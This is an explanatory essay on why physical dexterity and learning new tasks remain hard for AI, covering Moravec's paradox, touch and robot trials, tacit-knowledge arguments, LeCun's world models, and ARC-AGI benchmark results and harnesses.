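In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to get a computer to play draughts or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, but very hard to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. People now use the term "Moravec's paradox" for the general pattern that tasks that are hard for people can be easy for machines, and vice versa.

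Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly left fewer descendants. Abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old. Evolution has refined the older skills so thoroughly that they feel effortless, which leads people to underestimate how complicated they are.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, described the same reversal in a 2021 column for Communications of the ACM. Babies recognise faces and put things in their mouths long before they can reason, while AI played chess long before it had any competence in perception. But he noted that machines learned to recognise cats, faces and voices only after the internet had made labelled examples plentiful. This suggests a different explanation for the paradox, that robot hands may lag because nobody has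 recorded suitable examples. Seeing is about as ancient as grasping, yet networks learned to recognise objects within a few years of getting enough photographs.

*ROSWORLD* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) measured the gap between knowing how to do a task and being able to carry it out with a robot. It tested five leading models on 40 ordinary computer tasks, such as editing a document or changing a setting. In one version, the model sent clicks and keystrokes straight to the software. In the other, it saw the screen through cameras and used a simulated robot to work a keyboard and mouse. GPT-6 Astra completed 39 tasks in software, but 28 with a pair of robot hands and 23 with a single arm holding a rigid probe. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash each completed at least 31 in software and none with the robot.

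The models could mostly identify which key to press. Their most common mistake was missing it, either by stopping in the air above it or by pressing the gap between two keys. GLM-5.3-Flash reported a "breakthrough" in tracking its arm while its forearm was lying on the keyboard, where it pressed keys 35 times. The simulator also froze the scene while a model was reasoning, which isn't possible with real objects. However, these were general-purpose models, and records of people using a computer contain nothing about where a robot's forearm is.

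### What a hand feels

Robot companies hope to close the gap by training on an enormous number of examples, the approach that worked for images and text. Figure and Tesla, which both build humanoid robots, film people doing chores and train networks to produce similar movements. In September 2025, Rodney Brooks argued in his essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that this will fail because video leaves out touch.

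The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Merkel cells respond to gentle pressure and let people feel shape and texture. Meissner corpuscles pick up the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Other nerve endings detect stretched skin, and sensors in the muscles and tendons register how hard the muscles are pulling.

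Brooks links to two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, she repeats the task with her fingertips numbed by an anaesthetic. She can still see what she is doing and feel the rest of her hand, but she fails to pick up several matches, fumbles with the one she gets, and takes four times as long.

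The rest of his argument is about data. Deep learning succeeded with speech, images and text, but in each case the data came in a form that people had already developed for other purposes. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs. Cameras and screens preserve the arrangement of a scene well enough for someone elsewhere to recognise it. Writing breaks language into reusable pieces. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store, send and play back touch, so the internet holds billions of pictures and pages but no large store of what hands feel.

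Brooks also thinks that most projects teach robots the wrong thing. They train a network to map current sensor readings to the robot's next action, but people seem to follow a plan, such as "get hold of the match, then turn it round", and use touch to adjust it as they go.

He discloses a commercial interest. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why it builds them if humanoids will soon take over.

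Some of the best objections came from readers of the essay. One pointed out that the woman in the film had learned to strike matches with feeling fingertips and then lost the feeling, so the film doesn't rule out a machine learning the task with other sensors. Brooks answered that he has nothing against other sensors and denies only that ordinary cameras are enough. Another reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's and well short of what factory work or nursing requires. A third recalled that sceptics had once said machines could never master language without access to the things words refer to. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks touch is indispensable in principle, but the same reader added that language models had needed an internet's worth of text.

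Figure has since moved some way towards Brooks's position. Its robots now have touch sensors in their hands and cameras in their palms, according to the company's *Introducing Helix 02*. The Decoder reports that the fingertips respond to forces as light as three grams. But Figure is still relying on video too. Its first result from human video alone, described in *Project Go-Big*, was a robot walking through a home on command, which needs no touch in the fingers. Alexander Levi's column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, gives the company's figures for Index, its collection of human behaviour. More than 86,000 people a week contribute film from phones and wearable cameras, adding 35 minutes of video every second, or about 50,000 hours a day. If that rate holds, robots will soon have plenty of examples to learn from, but a phone doesn't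 record how hard someone is gripping.

Data on smell is similarly scarce. Phones have cameras and microphones but nothing that records odours, and collections that pair molecules with descriptions of their smell cover only thousands of them. Even so, in a 2023 study in *Science*, a network trained on only about 5,000 molecules described the smell of new ones about as well as a trained person. But the network was given the chemical structure of single molecules. A kitchen or a gas leak gives off a mixture, which a machine would first have to detect.

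### Demonstrations and trials

Figure's films show its new hands taking a single pill from a box, unscrewing a bottle cap and pushing 5 ml out of a syringe. A film like this shows that the robot did the task once, but not how often it fails or whether it could open a different bottle.

In *Where Autonomy Works*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) tried to distinguish such demonstrations from dependable performance. In one demonstration, a robot from the company Physical Intelligence unlocked a door with a key, about five times as slowly as a person. It turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on that lock. The company's robots succeeded about 52% of the time across the set of difficult tasks that included this one. The closest any robot had come to assembling IKEA furniture was holding the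 planks while a person put in all the screws. Apart from specialised kitchen machines, no robot had made pasta or a salad.

Trials with a fixed task and a count of failures are more informative. The table orders some of them by how much was new to the robot.

| Trial | What was new to the robot | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels for ten commercial customers (DYNA Robotics) | Very little | 99% passed the quality check |
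| Tasks practised on site from 100 demonstrations each, best system on each of three kinds of robot arm | Positions of the objects | 82% to 94% |
| Three chores in 30 homes (Figure) | The home and the objects | 56% |
| Tasks invented on site, rated easier | The place, the objects and the task | 31% |
| Tasks invented on site, rated hardest | The place, the objects and the task | 0.4% |

These trials used different robots and tasks, so novelty isn't the only reason for the decline. But the decline fits what happened with image networks and X-rays, where accuracy fell when the test data differed from the training data.

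Figure ran its trial in the San Francisco Bay Area and published the results in September 2026. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules. The robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold towels, or make a bed. It had practised these chores elsewhere, with other objects. Figure set the grading rules in advance, gave no credit for partial success, and counted a run as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts (56%). A network of the same design, with the same practice but no earlier training on Index, succeeded in 9%.

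That is a large effect, and it counts against the idea that robots learn nothing useful from watching people. It doesn't settle the argument with Brooks, because the chores need little fine touch. Lighting a match would be a better test. A towel counted as folded if its four corners came within an inch (2.5 cm) of each other. Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson had estimated that robots trained on demonstrations work to within about 1 to 3 cm, and had named towels as something they could fold without a sense of touch.

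The two lowest rates come from *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a much broader trial of robots in 124 places in Singapore, Malaysia and China, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. At each place, an operator made up a task with whatever was there and had two systems try it in turn, without knowing which was which. On tasks the operators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, the systems succeeded 30.7% of the time. On the hardest tasks, they completed only 3.5% of the intermediate steps on average. No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category of task, such as stacking things or opening and closing them.

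Practice helped a great deal. In the second part of the study, Nguyen and colleagues gave five robot-trained networks 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded where the test would take place. The best network then completed 93.6% of attempts on a two-armed robot. But the networks' skills could be oddly narrow. One opened a drawer in all 25 attempts but never got a marker into its holder, and another had nearly the reverse results. On a walking humanoid, none of the networks completed any attempt at the five tasks.

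General-purpose models did about as well as the robot-trained ones when neither had practised. In 901 comparisons, the general model got further in 394, the robot-trained network got further in 265, and they tied in the rest. This is surprising if physical skill needs a special kind of training, but the robot-trained networks usually failed, so matching them is a modest achievement.

A model's scores on robot tasks also depend heavily on its harness, the software that controls its inputs, memory and tools. The survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that researchers have reported success rates from 22% to 85% for GPT-6 Astra on the same 42 robot tasks. Some of the difference comes from the test rules, such as how many attempts or demonstrations the model gets. A single success rate therefore means little without a description of the harness and test rules.

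Robots already do useful work in places that people can arrange around them. Amazon's Vulcan arms handle items as varied as books and bags of sweets, and roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse systems succeed more than 99% of the time. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, a Figure humanoid moved over 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, roughly one every 50 seconds, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. BMW put up extra barriers for it. The battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug in connectors, with a claimed reliability of 99%. These jobs are some evidence against Brooks's forecast that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away, though neither BMW nor CATL has shown that its robots pay for themselves.

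Household robots are a long way behind. 1X is taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home robot, but owners can book a remote human expert to supervise it during unfamiliar or complicated chores.

### Knowledge people cannot state

Someone who can strike a match can't say how hard their fingers press on it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what people know how to do but cannot fully put into words. *Tacit knowledge* (2009) traces the term to his 1958 book *Personal Knowledge*. His best-known summary of the idea is that "we can know more than we can tell".

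The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used a similar idea to argue against early AI, which relied on hand-written rules. A learner driver may follow a rule about what speed to change gear at, but an experienced driver feels when to do it. Dreyfus denied that the experienced driver is still following rules without noticing. If he was right, programmers can't recover the rules by interviewing experts, because the experts aren't following any. Adding more rules doesn't help either. "Keep a safe distance" means different things in rain, in heavy traffic and behind a cyclist, and a rule for each case needs further rules about when it applies.

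Lowney (2026) recalls in *The Rise of the Machine* that Dreyfus concluded computers could never drive cars, because driving depends on skills that nobody can spell out as instructions. Dreyfus was largely right that these skills can't be spelled out, but engineers managed to build driverless taxis without most of the instructions.

Peter Denning, a computer scientist best known for his work on computer memory, has revived the argument in his 2026 book *Turing's Mistake*. His publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists five kinds of tacit knowledge that he thinks "elude machine learning":

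- common sense
- everyday dealings with other people and our surroundings
- feelings and perceptions
- skilled performance, such as playing the violin
- social and historical culture

Denning's reason is what he calls the representation problem. A computer can work only on data and instructions in a physical form it can process, such as bits. He argues that tacit knowledge can never get into a machine, because people can't explain it and don't know what to measure in the body to reveal it. His evidence includes Cyc, a project that spent 40 years collecting 25 million statements of common sense without producing a program with enough common sense to be an expert.

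The weakness in the argument is that knowledge people can't write down may still be encoded. Nobody can write down how to recognise a face, but a network's weights encode it well enough for the network to recognise faces. Five years before Denning's book, Kambhampati wrote that deep learning had made its great advances in precisely the areas where people's knowledge is tacit, because a network can learn from examples what nobody can explain. Kurt Fenstermacher had argued even earlier, in a 2005 paper quoted in Meta-Guide's *Can artificial intelligence generate tacit knowledge?*, that people's inability to explain something doesn't imply that it has no formal representation.

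Balance is one example. The robotics company Figure says it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code for keeping its robot stable with a single network, trained in simulation and on more than 1,000 hours of human movement. The engineers didn't have to find out what people know about staying upright.

Common sense, the first item on Denning's list, has also proved learnable to a considerable degree. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency*, a study from July 2026, tested a robot-trained network that put named objects in a basket or on a plate in 19 of 20 attempts. The network failed all 20 times when asked instead for the object that goes into ratatouille, or the one that would mend a mug, though its manual skill was not the problem. Pigey, the study's proposed system, coordinates the robot's skills and got all 20 right. This was an easy test of common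 sense, however, because there were so few objects to choose from.

Tsoukas (2002) states the case for tacit knowledge more carefully than Denning does. He says that nobody can capture or convert it, and that it shows only in what people do. But training sets record what people do, so a machine might still learn a skill if the recording includes the parts that matter. For hand skills, Brooks has a good reason to think that video doesn't include them.

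Some of Polanyi's admirers have come to see neural networks as support for his ideas, but they still contrast people with machines. In *AI and Body Knowing Revolution and Renewal in Philosophy*, Lowney (2026) calls the recent progress of AI a strong validation of Polanyi's account of how knowing works. This is awkward, because Polanyi thought tacit knowledge was what separated people from computers. Lowney instead draws the boundary between living systems and mechanical ones.

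Kambhampati's column mostly made the opposite complaint, that researchers had become so fond of learning from examples that they ignored knowledge people can easily state. One group had trained a network on billions of Rubik's Cube examples, although the puzzle has simple rules. He compared this to a new employee who refuses to read the company's procedures and insists on working them out by watching.

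### Feeling, culture and community

Denning himself says that neural networks develop their own tacit knowledge, which people can't read. He therefore concedes that a machine can have knowledge nobody put into words, so he has to argue that there are particular kinds of human knowledge a machine can't acquire.

Bodily feeling is the best candidate for something robots would lack. Denning writes that a robot could imitate a violinist but, having no biological body, could not grasp how the musician or the audience feels. He may be right, but it is unclear how this limits the robot's ability. If the violinist's feelings change the playing, the difference is audible and a network can train on it. If they don't, a robot without them could play just as well. The argument may show that a machine misses something valuable about music, but not that it can't perform it.

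Denning argues that every remark rests on shared cultural assumptions, which came from earlier conversations that rested on still earlier ones, without end. Nobody could list all these assumptions. But a language model trains on a vast number of those conversations and can learn the assumptions without a list, just as it learned grammar without a rule book.

The sociologist Harry Collins makes a subtler version of this argument in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). He thinks a machine could have bodily skills such as balancing on a bicycle, because science can explain them even though most people can't. But riding in traffic also depends on social conventions, which differ between cities and change over time. A cyclist has to know when to catch a driver's eye and how far to trust a wave. Collins calls this collective tacit knowledge. It exists only in a community, and he thinks the only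 way to get it is to take part in the community's life.

Like Dreyfus, Collins predicted that computers would never drive, so driverless taxis are evidence against him too. He could fairly reply that their oddest mistakes, at school buses and around police cars slowing the traffic, came when they had to understand what other people were doing and why. Language models are a harder case for him, since they have learned many conventions from a community's records without living in it. A weaker form of his claim is still plausible. Like an emigrant, a model with fixed weights will slowly fall behind the changing conventions of the people it learned from, unless it can look up what has changed.

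### A child's eyes and a library

Yann LeCun also thinks language models lack something people get from living in the world, but he expects other machines to learn it. At a 2026 conference in Paris, covered in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he echoed Moravec by saying that no machine can do what a ten-year-old or even a house cat can, which he blames on the training data.

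His favourite argument compares quantities. All the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes his estimate that the optic nerve carries about a megabyte per second. That gives

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 1,000,000 bytes ≈ 6 × 10¹³ bytes,

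which LeCun rounds up to 10¹⁴. A small child has therefore taken in about as much data by looking as the largest language model has by reading. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never lead to human-level intelligence.

The numbers are very rough. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) records an earlier version, which gave the child about 10¹⁵ bytes and the model about 10¹³, and put the child ahead by a factor of 50. Since then the estimate for the child has fallen about tenfold and the estimate for text has risen tenfold, which eliminates the child's lead. LeCun's conclusion has stayed the same, so it can't depend much on the totals.

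Bytes are a poor measure of learning, since an hour of staring at a wall delivers as many as an hour in a playground. LeCun accepts that video is repetitive but thinks this helps, because a system can learn only from patterns that recur. People who are blind from birth are a more serious problem for the comparison, because they receive none of these visual bytes and still develop common sense. They do have hearing, touch and their own movements, so their example supports the case for learning from the physical world but not LeCun's emphasis on the optic nerve.

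Others reply that text makes up for its small size by being dense with information. *Training on massive amounts of text offsets lack of exposure* points out that GPT-3 trained on about 500 billion words, while a child might hear 100 million by the age of ten. The training text records what a vast number of people thought worth mentioning, so a model that has never seen a sunrise can describe one. But people rarely write down what everyone can do without thinking, such as how to hold a match.

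Frank (2023) estimates that a five-year-old has heard at most about 60 million words, roughly one for every 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in GPT-3's training data. Children may need so few words because they see and handle what the words refer to, which would support LeCun, or because the brain is better at learning from few examples.

Most leading models also learn from pictures, and some from video. LeCun replies that these models turn pictures into word-like pieces and mix them with text, which he thinks loses most of what matters physically. He told his audience at Brown University that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the results of their actions. That describes the forearm on the keyboard fairly well, but it is too sweeping for programming, where an agent can often foresee what a change will do.

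LeCun left Meta, where he had led AI research for 12 years, to build world models at his own company, AMI. A network trained to predict the next frame of a video, which is the obvious way to build a world model, tends to produce a blur. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, and a certain pixel will be white (1) if it goes left and black (0) if it goes right. If the network predicts 1, its squared error is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 0.5. If it predicts 0.5, its squared error is always 0.25. The network therefore does best by predicting grey on both sides, even though the ball will only go to one.

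In his alternative, called JEPA, one part of the system converts each scene's pixels into a shorter list of numbers, and another part predicts the next scene's list, rather than its pixels, from the current one. The list can leave out details that nobody could foresee, such as where each drop lands when a bottle falls, and still record that the bottle will fall. A robot could then choose an action by comparing the predicted results of several. Training has to prevent the system from giving every scene the same list, which would make its predictions perfect but useless.

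LeCun says AMI's models can already detect when something physically impossible happens in a video. Detecting an impossible event is easier than planning a movement that works. He expects the models to be used first to control factories and engines, not in homes. The Figure trial gives his view some indirect support. Its network started from random weights and trained on human behaviour, whereas the company's previous system started from a model trained on pictures and text. But Figure compared the new network with one that had no such training at all, so the result doesn't show that video works better than text.

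## The ARC puzzles, a test of learning something new

François Chollet argues that most AI tests measure what a system can already do, when they should measure how quickly it can learn something new. In 2019 he published a set of puzzles designed to measure this, and for about five years they were some of the best evidence that deep learning lacked a basic human ability. AI systems have now nearly mastered all three versions of the test. On the third, a collection of games without instructions, the best score rose from under 1% in March 2026 to almost 100% in September.

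### Smooth functions and bought skill

In *The limitations of deep learning*, a 2017 post on the Keras Blog, Chollet compared a trained network to someone smoothing out a crumpled ball of paper. Each layer flattens the data a little more, until the cats, for example, are on one side of the sheet and the dogs on the other. Backpropagation can only adjust a function that has slopes, so the whole process has to be smooth. A smooth function fitted to many examples gives good answers for inputs that fall between them, which is called interpolation. Training doesn't constrain the function's answers for inputs further away.

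Chollet called this "local generalization". He wrote that people are also capable of "extreme generalization", coping with situations unlike any they have met. His example was landing a rocket on the moon. A network would need thousands or millions of trial launches to learn the right settings, whereas engineers can work out the physics and succeed in one or a few attempts.

Chollet drew a much stronger conclusion than Darwiche did in the same year. He wrote that anything requiring reasoning, including programming, was out of reach for deep learning models "no matter how much data you throw at ...". Even with millions of product descriptions and the matching source code, he said, nobody could train a network to turn a new description into a program. Language models now do this every day, so that forecast was wrong. In his defence, he was describing networks that map an input to an output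 in one go, while today's models write a program in many steps and test it as they go.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) asked how to test for the missing ability. He argued that skill at a task reveals little about intelligence, because developers can reach any level of skill by building in knowledge or adding training data. If one chess player reaches a certain standard after 100 games and another reaches it after 10 million, they are equally skilled, but the first is much better at learning.

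He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A system is more intelligent if it needs less built-in knowledge and less experience to reach a given level of skill across a range of tasks. Tasks that differ more from the system's experience count more.

### A puzzle with two examples

Chollet's test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. The solver usually sees two to six examples and has to apply the rule to a new grid. Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 squares and ten colours, but a made-up one with nine squares shows the idea. R, G and B are red, green and blue squares, and dots are empty ones.

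| | Example 1, before | Example 1, after | Example 2, before | Example 2, after | Test, before | Test, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | · R · | · · · | · · · | · · · | · · B | · · · |
| Middle row | · · · | · · · | G · · | · · · | · · · | · · B |
| Bottom row | · · · | · R · | · · · | G · · | · · R | · · R |

The first example fits at least two rules, "turn the grid upside down" and "everything falls to the bottom". Turning the second grid upside down would have left the green square where it was, so the squares must be falling. In the test, the red square is already at the bottom and the blue one lands on top of it. Neither example had two squares in the same column, but people assume that solid things don't pass through each other.

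Chollet tried to make the puzzles require only this kind of knowledge, which he thinks is nearly innate in people. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help. Two examples are also far too few to train an ordinary network from scratch.

### From program search to reasoning models

The table shows scores over time on ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. The competition results up to 2025 come from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop. The scores for commercial models in 2026 come from ARC Prize's *Results* page.

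| Date | System | Main method | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Competition winner | Program search | about 20% | |
| 2024 | Competition entry | Training at test time | 53.5% | |
| December 2024 | Preview of OpenAI's o3 | Written reasoning | 75.7% | |
| 2025 | Competition winner, NVIDIA | Artificial practice puzzles and training at test time | | 24% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Written reasoning | 98.5% | 89.2% |
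| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | Written reasoning | 98.5% | 95.8% |

The 2020 winner tried combinations of simple hand-written operations, such as flipping a grid or recolouring a shape, until one reproduced the examples. It didn't rely on deep learning. With 100 operations there are 100 million chains of four and 10 billion chains of five, so the search is too slow to find a rule that takes many steps.

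Training at test time was deep learning's first big success on the ARC puzzles. The system takes the two or three examples in a puzzle, makes variations by rotating them or swapping colours, and briefly trains on these before it answers. Its weights adapt to each puzzle instead of staying fixed after the initial training, as a network's weights ordinarily do.

Reasoning models such as o3 mostly keep their weights fixed and reason in writing instead. A model can propose a rule, check it against the examples and, if it fails, try another. ARC Prize (2025) called this kind of process a "refinement loop" and credited it with much of that year's progress. The foundation says that language models without such reasoning still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Chollet was therefore at least partly right about networks that answer in one go, but deep networks that write down their reasoning and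 read it back have proved far more capable.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, needs longer chains of reasoning than the first version. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 before. The winner of the 2025 competition spent only $0.20 per puzzle but got just 24% right, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Entrants can't use the internet, which excludes commercial models such as GPT and Claude, as ARC Prize points out. A year later, Yi-Chia Chen, competing for the Austrian group Fields Model, scored 91.25% under these restrictions. Three other teams also passed the 85% needed for the grand prize, according to the group's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

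Some of this skill probably came from training on similar puzzles. ARC Prize believes that developers have, deliberately or not, trained the leading models on huge numbers of them. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, and can repeat this until the model has practised on millions. The foundation's evidence is a remark in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3. ARC's files represent colours as numbers, and the model correctly wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC.

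A much smaller system can also score well on ARC-AGI-1 with specialised training. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights that trained only on ARC puzzles. Training and testing took about four hours on one chip. The network solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, though nobody would say it had general ability. It scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, so the later test was much harder to pass through specialised training.

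A correct grid also doesn't prove that a model has learned the rule in a form it can use elsewhere. *PotARCin* (2026) therefore proposes testing whether a model can apply the rule it inferred to closely related problems.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 simple games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The player has to experiment, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a series of moves. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each game has at least six levels, which build on one another.

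The designers tried to stop a player from relying on a single method. They checked whether one program that solved two games could be less than half as long as two separate programs combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. They also had a program press keys at random up to a million times to make sure luck alone would not get a player past the easy first level.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 458 volunteers from the general public tested the games in San Francisco, in 90-minute sessions with one attempt at each game. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two people completed each one, not that a typical person completes them all. The foundation's figures for the 25 public games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. Everyone who tried the easiest game finished it, but only 2 of 14 people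 finished one of the hardest.

The score depends on the number of moves as well as on success. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the original formula for each level:

score = (human moves ÷ machine moves)²,

with a maximum of 100%. If the human figure is 10 moves, a machine that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets

(10 ÷ 100)² = 1%.

Squaring was meant to discourage machines from trying everything. It also means that a machine can score 1% despite a good deal of success. The human figure originally came from the second-best of about ten players, which was a demanding standard.

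ARC Prize later switched from the second-best player to the median player, because one unusually lucky run could set the standard for a level. If the second-best player took 10 moves and the median player 16, a machine that took 20 would now score 64% on that level instead of 25%. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level to 115%, so that a very good result on one level could make up for a slightly poor result on another. It says the two changes together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

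At the launch, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. The foundation then studied 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which also scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that in one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by the sixth move that one key turned a bucket and another poured paint. But it never inferred that it had to line up the bucket first to copy the picture in the corner. The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 misidentified a game about combining keys as Breakout, the game whose paddle and wall Marcus had written about in 2018.

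### Why the harness matters so much

Scores rose steeply from July. The table gives each model's score with ARC Prize's standard harness and, where available, with a harness that uses its developer's memory features. The last three standard-harness scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Developer's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
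| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

A game can take hundreds of moves. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes and loses the rest of its reasoning between moves. This is a bit like a chess game in which a new player makes each move using the previous player's notes. OpenAI's features keep the reasoning and summarise the older parts when the record gets too long.

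ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", compared with 62.7% with the standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at $18,817 compared with $26,098, presumably because the model didn't have to work out the same things repeatedly.

Both the model and the harness contributed to GPT-6 Astra's higher score. A comparison that spread widely in September set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, rightly criticises it because the two figures came from different harnesses. But the article's title overstates the harness's role. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. With OpenAI's features, Sol scored 38.3% and Astra 99.9%, although OpenAI measured the 38.3%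 itself and may have used slightly different settings.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet thinks it is fair for a harness to use general settings available to every customer, but not software built for the benchmark. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard harness. That is reasonable to want from a machine, but the scores with the reasoning kept seem fairer for a comparison with people, because the volunteers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

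There is good reason to be wary of harnesses designed for the games. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had built a special harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a more general harness. It has the model write a program that imitates the game, check the program against every move so far, and test plans in the program before acting. In July, Claude Opus 4.8 reached about 99% with this harness, with Fable 5 taking over games that went badly, compared with Opus 4.8's official score of 1.5%. These were the public games, on which anyone can practise, but the result suggests that models already had much of the ability they needed and lacked a good way of organising it.

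It also gives some support to Marcus's case for symbolic tools, though the network wrote the programs, as it does in Claude Code. In September GPT-6 Astra did even better on hidden games without anyone prescribing this method. It invented a compact notation for its notes, which it used, for instance, to record the lengths of several moving bars and the order in which to change them. When ARC Prize separately allowed it to run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added rules for combat and a model of how the guards moved, and compared the model's predictions with what happened. This is a world model of the kind LeCun says today's agents lack, though only of a very small world.

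### Fewer moves than people

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that even a machine that could finish a game would probably need much more trial and error than a person, and so would still use more moves. The foundation now says this was wrong, except for systems that rely on brute force. With OpenAI's features and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize observed that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

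This result is more important than the 99.9%, because it concerns efficiency, which Chollet's definition is about. The comparison also held the machine to a fairly high standard, because the human median for each level includes only people who completed it.

But the count covers only moves made in the game. Chollet's definition also takes into account a system's earlier experience, and GPT-6 Astra had trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. People also bring years of experience and evolved abilities to a new game, and nobody knows how to measure these on the same scale as a model's training. The result shows that a heavily trained model can learn a new game quickly, but it doesn't establish that the model acquired this ability as efficiently as a child does.

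The $18,817 run cost at least $170 per game, since there are at most 110 games outside the public set. By comparison, ARC Prize paid its volunteers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Learning, or practice at the format

The strongest doubts about the rise in scores came after Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July. Anthropic developed it after the test's format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. Guanghan Ning ran Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it scored 43.4, about the same as Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and that its lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. It did worse than Opus 4.8 in a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar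 way.

Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on puzzles of the same type. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result could be a fluke, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole, though by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. Neither had evidence of what Anthropic had trained on.

Practice with the format probably explains part of the rise, but probably not all of it. Developers couldn't train on the hidden games, and ARC Prize had checked that the games had different solutions. A model could still learn habits from similar games, such as trying each key once, writing down what changed and testing a guess before relying on it. Lake and Baroni's network learned to recombine words through similar practice. Habits like these are part of being good at learning, but it is unclear how far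 they carry over to work that looks nothing like a grid game.

ARC Prize is pessimistic about that. It argues in its technical report that reasoning models do well only where they have plenty of knowledge and an exact way to check answers, whereas human reasoning "is *not* bound by domain knowledge". This plausibly describes where AI has advanced fastest, including in mathematics, but it overstates human ability, because people also reason much better about things they know.

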